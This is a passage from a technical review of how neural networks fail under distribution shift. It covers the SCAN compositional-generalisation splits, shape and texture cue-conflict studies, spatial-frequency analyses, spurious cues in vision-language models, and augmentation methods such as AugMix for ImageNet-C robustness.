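For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained the networks on all 16,990 commands that need 22 actions or fewer and tested them on the remaining 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. No SCAN command needs exactly 23. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which needs 25 actions. All of its words appear in the training commands, but none of those commands needs so long a sequence.

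The overall-best network got 13.8 per cent of the test commands right, and nearly all its successes were on the shortest sequences in the test set. The best result for any configuration was 20.8 per cent, from a GRU with attention and a single layer of only 50 units. Telling the networks how many actions to produce helped, but did not solve the problem.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) distinguishes productivity, the ability to go beyond the lengths in the training data, from systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts and rules. The length split tests both because of how the grammar works. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no training command can contain it, and the same is true for the other verbs. A count through the grammar shows that phrases of this kind occur in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands, or about 80 per cent. In these commands, a network must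 combine a verb, "around" and "thrice" for the first time as well as produce a longer sequence. The low scores therefore do not show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

### A new verb

The best-known SCAN test is the one closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that anyone who can understand one sentence can understand others built from the same parts. The training set contains "jump" on its own and every command without "jump", including "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set contains all the longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". This tests lexical generalisation, the use of a known word in a new position. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) note in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that the original SCAN has no test of structural generalisation, the use of a known phrase structure in a new position.

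Lake and Baroni made sure that the networks saw the new word "jump" often by repeating it in the training data. According to the sizes listed by TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library that distributes SCAN, the training file for "jump" has 14,670 lines. Of these, 13,203 are commands without the word, and the other 1,467, a tenth of the total, are copies of the one-word command "jump".

The overall-best network got 0.08 per cent of the 7,706 test commands right. In the median of its five runs, it got two commands right. The best configuration got 1.2 per cent right.

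The networks did much better on the same test with "turn left" as the new command. The overall-best network got 90.0 per cent right and the best configuration 90.3 per cent. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that LTURN, unlike JUMP, occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left". The "turn left" test also holds back much less of the language, with 1,208 test commands, and leaves phrases such as "turn around left" in the training set.

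Lake and Baroni added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set to give the networks evidence that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. With 4 of these examples, the overall-best network got 4.1 per cent of the other "jump" commands right. Its accuracy rose to 15.3 per cent with 8 examples, 70.2 per cent with 16 and 89.9 per cent with 32. Lake and Baroni concluded that lack of evidence about the word could not fully explain the networks' failures, since a learner with general rules should need only one or two examples.

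Part of this slow improvement, however, came from the way Lake and Baroni trained the networks. They had always trained for a fixed number of steps. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiments but set aside a tenth of each training set and used it to decide when to stop training. The table compares the percentage of "jump" commands that the networks got right in each study.

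| Longer "jump" commands in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni, overall-best network | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 15.3 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Bastings and colleagues, GRU with attention | 12.5 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 80.3 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

A single example raised the GRU's score from 12.5 to 58.2 per cent. A learner with a rule for "twice" would still not behave this way, but the result weakens the claim that such networks need many examples before they treat a new verb like the old ones. The original test remained hard, as the best average in the new experiments was 12.5 per cent and results varied a good deal between runs. The length split did not become easier either, with a best score of 18.1 per cent.

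Bastings and colleagues also doubted whether a high SCAN score means much. A network can work out most of the actions in a SCAN answer from the command, phrase by phrase, without keeping track of the actions it has already given. To test this, they removed the connections that feed the decoder's previous output back into it. On the "turn left" test, the modified GRU scored 90.8 per cent, against 59.1 per cent for the original. They then reversed the task, so that the network had to produce the command from the actions. On a random split of this version, the modified network scored 51.2 per cent, while the original scored 99.8. A network can therefore do very well on SCAN with a simple method of translation that does poorly on a closely related task.

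### New combinations of familiar words

"Jump" is an awkward test of compositional generalisation because the network has to learn what kind of word "jump" is from a single context and also combine it with other words. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) built four splits that remove the difficulty of learning a new word. Every word occurs often and in varied commands during training, and only a particular combination is missing.

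The splits use the symmetry between "left" and "right". For instance, a network sees "jump left", "jump right" and "jump around left", and has to work out "jump around right". Loula and colleagues used Lake and Baroni's best overall network and again averaged five runs. They left the corresponding "turn" phrases out of both the training and test sets because "turn" follows slightly different rules and including it lowered the scores.

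| Combination missing from training | What the network still sees | Test commands | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "around right" with the other three verbs | 1,173 | 98.4 |
| Any verb + "right" | "opposite right", "around right" and all uses of "left" | 4,476 | 23.5 |
| Any verb + "opposite right" | "right" alone, "around right" and all uses of "left" | 4,476 | 47.6 |
| Any verb + "around right" | "right" alone, "opposite right" and all uses of "left" | 4,476 | 2.5 |

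The "jump around right" split tests whether a network can use a familiar verb in a pattern it has learned from other verbs, and the network rarely failed. It scored low when the training data lacked the pattern itself, most clearly with "around right". The training data included "around" with "left", and "right" in many other phrases, but the network almost never combined "around" and "right" correctly.

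Leaving commands such as "run right" out of training, where "right" directly follows the verb, separates this problem from that of length. "Run right" needs only two actions, fewer than "run opposite right" or "run around right", which the network had seen, yet the network failed on more than three quarters of the test commands. Longer action sequences do seem to be harder, since the network did far better on "opposite right", which needs three actions, than on "around right", which needs eight. The score for "opposite right" is less certain than the others, with a standard deviation of almost 18 percentage points between runs.

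Baroni regards the "around right" split as a control for the objection that "jump" might be a different kind of word. The training data contain plenty of evidence that "left" and "right" work alike, so treating "right" as an exception after "around" would be much harder to justify than treating "jump" as one. A learner must still assume that the symmetry extends to "around", the one pattern where it has seen only "left".

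Loula and colleagues then measured how much direct evidence the network needed. They tested it on "jump around right" after training with "around right" missing, or present with one, two or three other verbs. One verb was enough for almost perfect accuracy. But including one verb adds about 1,100 training commands, because each phrase can occur in many longer ones. When the researchers added these commands gradually, accuracy reached about 70 per cent with 64 commands and peaked with 512. The network could apply a pattern to a new verb, but only after seeing many examples of the pattern with other verbs.

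### The invented word "daxy"

SCAN is tiny and artificial, so Lake and Baroni also tried a small translation experiment. They trained an LSTM with attention on 10,000 pairs of short English and French sentences that began with phrases such as "I am" and "they are". They then trained a new network on the same sentences plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste", using an invented adjective in each language.

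Lake and Baroni tested the network on eight new sentences, such as "he is not daxy" and "you are very daxy". All eight had "I", "you" or "he" as their subject, so the network could use "daxiste" unchanged every time. It translated only one correctly, "he is daxy". The result was the same with 100 copies instead of 1,000, and with one or ten copies the network got none right. During training, it had seen these sentence patterns with an average of 22 different adjectives or other predicates. For comparison, they tested the real adjective "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions in the training data, and the network got all eight sentences right.

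This result did not hold up well when Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own training procedure. Their GRU translated 70.8 per cent of the "daxy" sentences correctly from English to French, and 54.2 per cent from French to English. With "tired", the same type of network got 62.5 per cent right from English to French, so it handled the invented word at least as well as the real one. Eight sentences and three runs are too few to measure such differences precisely, but they do show that the original failure was not a general property of recurrent networks. The experiment is much weaker evidence than the SCAN splits, where most of the failures remained under the new training procedure.

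### Lake and Baroni's conclusion and their own objection

Lake and Baroni found that the networks could generalise well from few examples when the test commands resembled the training commands, which they called an important positive result. But the networks failed when they had to extract a general rule, such as "to translate 'x twice', translate x and repeat it". Lake and Baroni suggested that this might help to explain why neural networks need so much training data. A person who learns a new adjective can use it at once in any number of sentences, whereas a network may have to be trained on many sentences containing it.

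They also raised the objection that the failures could be a "trivial confirmation" of a principle everyone already accepted, because the length and "jump" splits deliberately break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.

Lake and Baroni reply that people do generalise to unfamiliar data when the data follow rules they have learned, so the principle does not describe all learners. They add that whether two sets of data differ depends on how one describes them. "Run twice" and "jump twice" are different strings of words, and only one of them is in the training set, but both are cases of "x twice". To a learner that worked with rules, the training and test commands would be quite similar, and they argue that the training data contain enough evidence to learn those rules.

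The 2018 SCAN paper had no human results to support its comparison with people. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) collected some for *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, asking 30 online participants to translate invented words into rows of coloured circles. Four of the words stood for single colours, and three were functions, such as one that repeated a colour three times. Like "jump" in SCAN, one colour word appeared only by itself in the 14 study examples but was in every test instruction. Once inattentive participants were excluded, people got 84.3 per cent of instructions with a single function right, and 76.0 per cent of those that combined functions. No recurrent network trained on the same 14 examples got more than 2.5 per cent right.

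This answers the charge of triviality by showing that some learners can cope with the shift, but the examples alone may not have pointed them to the right rules. The participants were adults with a lifetime of experience with language, while the networks started with random parameters, and the participants' mistakes suggest that they brought their own assumptions. Many of their wrong answers, for instance, gave each word exactly one circle, as if no word could be a function. A network might need similar assumptions, or training data that favour them, before it treats "jump" like "walk".

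Later researchers pursued both possibilities. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reported that several specialised methods had solved the "jump" and "around right" splits, though conventional networks still performed poorly. Moisio and colleagues kept a standard transformer but added 90 invented verbs to its training data, which raised its accuracy on "jump" from near zero to as much as 93 per cent.

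## What the failures show about learned correlations

ImageNet-C and SCAN show that models fail after a shift, and researchers have tried to infer from these failures which correlations the models had learned. A fall in accuracy is not enough to identify them, because relying on any of many cues could produce the same fall. Experiments that change one cue at a time, in either the test inputs or the training data, give much better evidence.

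### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, which are equally common, using two cues. The shape cue is right 85 per cent of the time, both in training and after a distribution shift. The texture cue is right 95 per cent of the time in training but only 50 per cent after the shift, which is chance level. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that among cats, for example, an error in one cue makes an error in the other no more or less likely.

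The best way to combine independent cues is to add up their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p adds ln(p / (1 − p)) in favour of the animal it points to:

- texture: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- shape: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

When the cues agree, their log-odds add up to 4.68, a probability of 99 per cent. When they disagree, the difference is 1.21 in favour of texture, a probability of 77 per cent. The best classifier for the training data therefore always gives the answer that texture indicates, and shape affects only its confidence. Its accuracy is 95 per cent in training and 50 per cent after the shift. A classifier that used only shape would get 85 per cent both times, but anyone comparing the two on a random split of the original data would choose the one that follows texture, even if they collected more data of the same kind.

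How the cue fails also matters. If the shift removed texture entirely instead of scrambling it, texture would add nothing to the total, and the same classifier would rely on shape alone and get 85 per cent right.

The fall from 95 to 50 per cent does not show that the classifier relied on texture. A classifier that relied on colour would lose just as much if colour had also been 95 per cent reliable in training and the shift had scrambled it too. Finding out which cue the classifier follows requires changing texture while keeping colour and shape fixed, and checking whether its answers change.

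### Pictures with conflicting shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran a test of this kind on convolutional networks (CNNs) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and the networks recognised them much less often than people did. But such pictures look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks might have failed for that reason alone.

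They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture conflict. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64 per cent. The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories, without being told whether to go by shape or texture.

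| | Answers matching the shape (%) | Answers matching the texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

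One likely reason for the networks' behaviour is that local detail is almost enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 that could combine information only within small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects, the correct class was among the network's five most likely answers for 70.0 per cent of photographs. This rose to 86.4 per cent with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary network. Texture on ImageNet is therefore similar to the 95 per cent cue in the worked example.

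ResNet-50's architecture does not force it to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the network on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When they then tested it on pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, 81 per cent of its answers matched the shape.

Reliance on texture would help explain the high error rates on noisy images. Random noise alters every small patch of a photograph but usually leaves the object's outline visible. The results for blur fit this explanation less well. Blur removes fine texture, so a network that relies on shape should cope with it better, but the retrained network did worse on blurred images than the original network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings had a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

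### Spatial frequencies

Spatial frequency describes more exactly what noise and blur do. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry large areas of light and colour, while high frequencies are narrow waves that carry fine detail and sharp edges. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. One network classified more than 30 per cent correctly from low frequencies alone, when the photographs looked like blobs of colour. Another classified about 50 per cent correctly from high frequencies that people could hardly see. ImageNet labels therefore correlate with patterns that people would not think to use.

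The corruptions in ImageNet-C affect different frequencies. Natural photographs are strongest in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it does most damage to the fine detail, which is in the high frequencies where the photograph is weakest. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones. When Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of a single frequency to images, a normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

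They also put a filter in front of a network to change which frequencies it could use. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each version of ResNet-50 classified correctly. For corrupted photographs, the figure is an average over the five severities.

| Test images | No filter | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
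| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

Removing high frequencies made the network less accurate on clean images but more accurate on noise and blur, by as much as 18 points on glass blur. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy on fog and contrast. These results are stronger evidence than the original errors because the researchers controlled what information the network received, and the errors changed mostly as predicted. The exception was JPEG compression, where both filters lowered accuracy.

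Frequency does not explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, adding random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. If only frequency mattered, this should have helped with fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. The researchers tentatively suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry too much of the image.

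A network's sensitivity to particular frequencies also varies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They also changed it by adding a term to the training objective, which improved accuracy on robustness tests.

### Is texture the right explanation?

High frequencies carry both texture and the edges of small parts, such as an eye or a wheel nut, so the filter experiments cannot separate the two. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tried to separate them by weakening one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used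 a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shape of small parts. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
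| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was weak, but only 28 per cent when small parts were out of order. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the conflict pictures were misleading.

Their results are consistent with the earlier ones, because a network can give texture the greater weight and still do fairly well without it. The classifier in the worked example follows texture in every conflict, but keeps 85 of its 95 points when texture disappears, because it can use shape instead. Conflict pictures test which cue decides the answer, whereas weakening one cue and leaving the others intact tests how much accuracy depends on that cue.

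Burgert and colleagues' criticisms of the conflict pictures are harder to dismiss. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the picture than the shape did. Some textures contained recognisable contours, such as parts of chairs. People answered by clicking on icons that showed object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

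The newer method also has problems, some of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. They found that smoothing left about half of the texture in place. Shuffling the pieces creates false edges along the grid, which may confuse a network whether or not it depends on local shape. Geirhos and colleagues had a similar problem with silhouettes.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further faults in the conflict pictures. Over the full set of ImageNet classes, convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. The usual score is a ratio of the two, so it doesn't reflect how low both are. A network that recognised 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures would get the same score as one that recognised 80 and 20 per cent. People also disagreed a good deal about which textures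 they saw.

Kim and colleagues therefore made 6,000 images that show either shape or texture in a purer form. On these, the texture share for ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The lower figure shows that the network can use both cues about equally well when it gets them separately, even though it favours texture when they conflict. For the classifier in the worked example, a similar calculation from its accuracy on each cue alone would give 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 0.53, even though it never chooses shape when the two conflict.

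The conflict method remains in use. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still relied mainly on texture when tested on small ImageNet images whose shape and texture conflicted, whereas networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

Networks such as ResNet-50 relied heavily on fine local detail, which includes both texture and the shapes of small parts. Their errors on ImageNet-C fit this explanation better than one based on texture alone, because noise and blur damage both kinds of detail. Burgert and colleagues estimated that a moderate Gaussian blur leaves about a third of an image's texture and two thirds of its edge structure. Poor accuracy on blurred images therefore cannot show whether the network needed texture or shape.

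The training data also affect which cue matters most. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite and medical images. The satellite networks relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did, probably because fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns. The medical networks relied more on colour.

### Misleading cues in vision-language models

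Misleading cues still seem to cause some errors in models trained on huge and varied collections of images and text, although such training might be expected to make models rely less on any single cue. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in vision-language models without deciding in advance what they would be. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In some of these, the model answers that it is raining because someone in the picture is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visibly shining.

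A plausible after-the-fact explanation may still be wrong, so Yang and colleagues tested each one. For each, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. They kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models. The 124 remaining cases make up the SpuriVerse benchmark. About a third involve objects that often occur together, and slightly more than a third involve a conspicuous object that draws the answer away from the object the question is about.

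The paired images make this much better evidence than a list of errors, but there are only ten images of each kind. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, and its answers were independent, it would still show a gap of 30 points or more in that direction about 13 per cent of the time. With three chances to pass, some of the 124 cases may have passed by chance.

The best of 15 models got 37.9 per cent of the original questions right, below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o had already got every one of these questions wrong, and models that make similar mistakes would do badly on any questions chosen this way. Low scores are therefore less surprising. The best score was 51.5 per cent on the generated images with the misleading cue, where this selection bias is smaller. The models got between 64 and 85 per cent of ordinary questions right.

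Yang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with some of the cues. Its accuracy on original questions with other cues rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, but its overall performance fell by 14 per cent. They take this fall as a sign that shortcuts normally help the model answer correctly. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would raise its accuracy on SpuriVerse but lower it elsewhere.

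### Why "turn left" transfers and "jump" does not

Researchers can count the correlations in SCAN's training data exactly. Accuracy was about 90 per cent on "turn left" and almost zero on "jump". Lake and Baroni explained this gap by noting that LTURN appears in many other training answers and JUMP does not, and the counts support their explanation.

In the "turn left" test, a count through the grammar shows that 13,146 of the answers to the 19,701 other training commands, or two thirds, contain LTURN. The network therefore learns to produce LTURN in many positions, before and after many other actions. In the "jump" test, none of the answers to the 13,203 other training commands contains JUMP, and the network produces JUMP only as a complete answer.

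In its median run, the network got two longer "jump" commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both fit this explanation because their answers begin with JUMP, as the one-word answer does.

Even with "turn left", the network had not learned a general rule. In a typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined another phrase to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", though a person who understood the first command would be unlikely to fail on the second.

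Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's states after it had read different commands. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two states, which is 1 if the states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The closest state to that for "jump" was the one for "run", at only 0.15. Similarly, "run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), while the nearest command to "jump twice" was "walk and walk" (0.19). The network had learned what "jump" means without representing it as the same kind of word as "run".

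When the network trained on a random split, "jump" did end up close to the other verbs, so the word itself was not the problem. But the low similarity may not have caused the errors, since the missing contexts in the training data could have produced both the low similarity and the errors. Adding some of those contexts is a more direct test, and it raised accuracy sharply, as the previous section described.

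### Errors on longer commands

A network can fail on the length split by stopping too early or by choosing the wrong actions. Lake and Baroni separated these two errors by supplying the correct length. If the network's most likely output was the stop signal before the answer reached that length, they used its second most likely output instead.

This raised the score of the best network overall, an LSTM, from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent, and that of the best network on this test, a GRU with attention, from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. Stopping at the wrong point therefore explains about half of the GRU's errors but only about a ninth of the LSTM's. Even with this help, the GRU did worse as answers became longer, getting 95.8 per cent of 24-action commands right but only 22.8 per cent of those with 48 actions.

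The LSTM got only commands of eight or nine words right, and in training every answer of 20 or more actions had belonged to a command of that length. This suggests that the network had learned to associate long answers with long commands.

However, a count through the grammar shows that every test command of seven words or fewer contains a phrase, such as "jump around left thrice", that never occurs in training. The network may have failed on these shorter commands because of the new phrase rather than the number of words. Testing this would require changing the number of words while keeping the phrases familiar, which SCAN's grammar does not allow for answers of 24 actions or more.

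### A rule or an exception

The training data in the "jump" test are consistent with at least two hypotheses. One is that "x twice" means doing x two times, whatever x is. The other is that this holds for every verb except "jump", and that "jump twice" means, say, a single JUMP. Since "jump twice" never occurs in training, both hypotheses predict every training answer perfectly. Bayes' rule shows what follows:

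P(rule | data) / P(exception | data) = [P(rule) / P(exception)] × [P(data | rule) / P(data | exception)]

The data are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the last ratio is 1. The data therefore don't favour either hypothesis, and the learner's choice depends on its inductive bias. The "jump" results suggest that the networks' bias did not favour the rule.

The shape and texture example is different because its training data favour texture. A classifier that uses only shape makes three times as many errors, so correcting the reliance on texture means giving up some accuracy on the original distribution or changing the data. In the "jump" test, a model can follow the rule without losing training accuracy, so a better bias would be enough. Real photographs probably combine the two cases, since a large network may be able to fit its training images almost perfectly with several combinations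 of cues.

### Predicting errors from internal representations

Two studies from 2026 apply the idea behind the "jump" and "run" comparison, using a network's internal states to predict which combinations it will get wrong.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, start from the fact that a network has to store many concepts in a limited number of dimensions. If two concepts point in similar directions, they may interfere when the network needs both at once. For a command with n different words, represented by the vectors a₁ to aₙ, they define

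interference = the largest value, over all words i, of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over the other words j

The calculation needs only the average state for each word, so it can give a prediction for a command the network has never processed.

Researchers trained small transformers on random shares of SCAN, from 4 to 80 per cent of the commands. Commands with more interference were usually harder. The strongest correlation between interference and correct answers was −0.28, in a network that had trained on 4 per cent of the commands and got 70 per cent of the test right. The corresponding correlations were −0.11 for how often the words occurred in training and −0.14 for how often they occurred together. Interference was the best of the three predictors in 11 of 13 settings, and it generally still predicted difficulty among commands with the same number of different words. Even so, a correlation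 of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in whether an answer is right.

Lu and colleagues link closeness to errors, whereas in the SCAN finding about "jump", Lake and Baroni's network did well with "run", which was close to "look". Both findings can hold because the two measures mostly concern different pairs of words. "Run" and "look" can replace each other in a command, so a rule learned for one can carry over to the other if they have similar representations. "Run" and "twice" have different roles in the same phrase, and a network has to keep them apart.

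Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, using only cases where the model could answer each step separately. The correlation was −0.21 after they subtracted the average state for each broad type of question, but +0.18 without this correction, so the conclusion depends on it. The evidence is also only correlational, since the researchers did not change the angles to see whether the errors would change.

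An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, did try to change the representations. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. If a network's representations worked like this, it would be possible to calculate the state for "jump twice" from the state for "jump" by applying a fixed function for "twice", and the same function would work for "walk". An and Du train such a function and measure how far its predictions are from the network's actual states:

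homomorphism error = average of ‖ state("x twice") − F_twice(state("x")) ‖²

The experiments used small transformers and a simplified version of SCAN, with up to 15 meaningless words inserted into the training commands. As the number of these words increased, the homomorphism error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer test commands fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. A curve fitted to the results accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy between noise levels. As expected, this figure is much higher than those of Lu and colleagues, because it is based on averages, while they predicted individual errors.

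An and Du then trained new networks with an extra term that penalised the homomorphism error. The error fell, and accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023). Because this was an intervention, it shows that adding the term improved generalisation on this small task, but it is less clear why. In the equations for the term, the target state for "jump twice" is the average of the states for "jump" and "twice", and the function receives both states as input. A function could learn to take the average and reach zero error whatever the network had learned. The penalty may therefore have helped in some other way, for example by keeping the states small or making training more stable.

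## Methods that raise corruption scores

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the usual way has an mCE of 76.7. By 2020, researchers had lowered this to 45.4 without enlarging the network, by changing the training images and adapting the network to the corrupted test images. The method determines how much of such an improvement would carry over to unfamiliar corruptions.

Small improvements also depend on the baseline. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) reports an mCE of 80.6 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 76.7 for Hendrycks and Dietterich's, although both networks had a clean error of 23.9 per cent. A difference of a few points between networks from different research groups may therefore not be due to the method under test.

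### Preprocessing and architecture

Histogram equalisation increases contrast by spreading out an image's brightness values. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs processed with a version that works on small regions. The network's mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, with slight improvements on nearly all corruptions, and its clean error also fell slightly.

Removing noise from the images before classifying them made the score worse, raising it from 76.7 to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that the filter probably also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. This would hurt ResNet-50, which depends on such detail.

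Changes to the architecture helped more. The multiscale networks Multigrid and MSDNet had mCEs about three points below ResNet-50's, perhaps because they are better at suppressing noise in individual pixels. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports an mCE of 68.2 for a ResNet-50 with added modules that use information from the whole image to weight each feature. The much deeper ResNet-152 had a higher mCE, 69.3, although it was more accurate on clean photographs.

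### Training on stylised and noisy images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images while keeping their labels. For example, Geirhos and colleagues designed stylised images to make networks rely less on texture. Training on these together with the original photographs lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, but raised its error on clean images from 23.9 to 25.4 per cent. The corruption error fell from 77 to 62 for pixelation but stayed at 80 for zoom blur.

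Adding random noise to the training images is simpler, but earlier studies found that it did little to help with other corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got better results by tuning the strength of the noise and leaving half of each training batch clean. In their tests, Gaussian noise worked best with a standard deviation of 50 per cent of the brightness range, compared with 38 per cent at ImageNet-C's highest severity.

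Training with added Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 49.4 per cent. Since Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, Rusak and colleagues also calculated accuracy without the three noise types, which rose from 42.3 to 47.1 per cent. These figures imply that accuracy on the noise types rose by about 32 points, from about 27 to 59 per cent, compared with about 5 points on the other corruptions.

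Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, which learned to generate the noise that most increased the classifier's error. They trained the two networks in turn, and included noise from earlier stages so that the classifier would remain robust to it. When the noise could be correlated between neighbouring pixels, accuracy reached 50.4 per cent on all of ImageNet-C and 47.0 per cent excluding the noise types. Ordinary adversarial training, which calculates a separate distortion for each image, made classifiers less accurate on corrupted images. In tests by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an mCE of 94.0, and its clean error almost doubled.

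### AugMix

AugMix combines simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in brightness and contrast, and used no noise or blur. For each training image x, the program takes these steps:

1. Draw three operations at random and apply the first, the first two or all three to x. Do this three times, starting from x each time, to get the altered images x₁, x₂ and x₃.
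2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and blend the altered images: x_aug = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the result with the original: x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.
4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second version of x.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Blending limits this, since on average half of the final image comes from the original. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers some support for staying close to the original. It compares methods on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style, and reports that every method that produced some images near the originals improved overall robustness, while a style-based method that produced none did not. This does not fit well with the lower mCE from stylised training, so closeness is unlikely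 to be the whole explanation.

The second part of AugMix is a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to the three versions of an image. Let p be the network's class probabilities for the original, p₁ and p₂ those for the altered versions, and M the average of all three. The training objective is

loss = L(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

JS(p, p₁, p₂) = [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)] / 3

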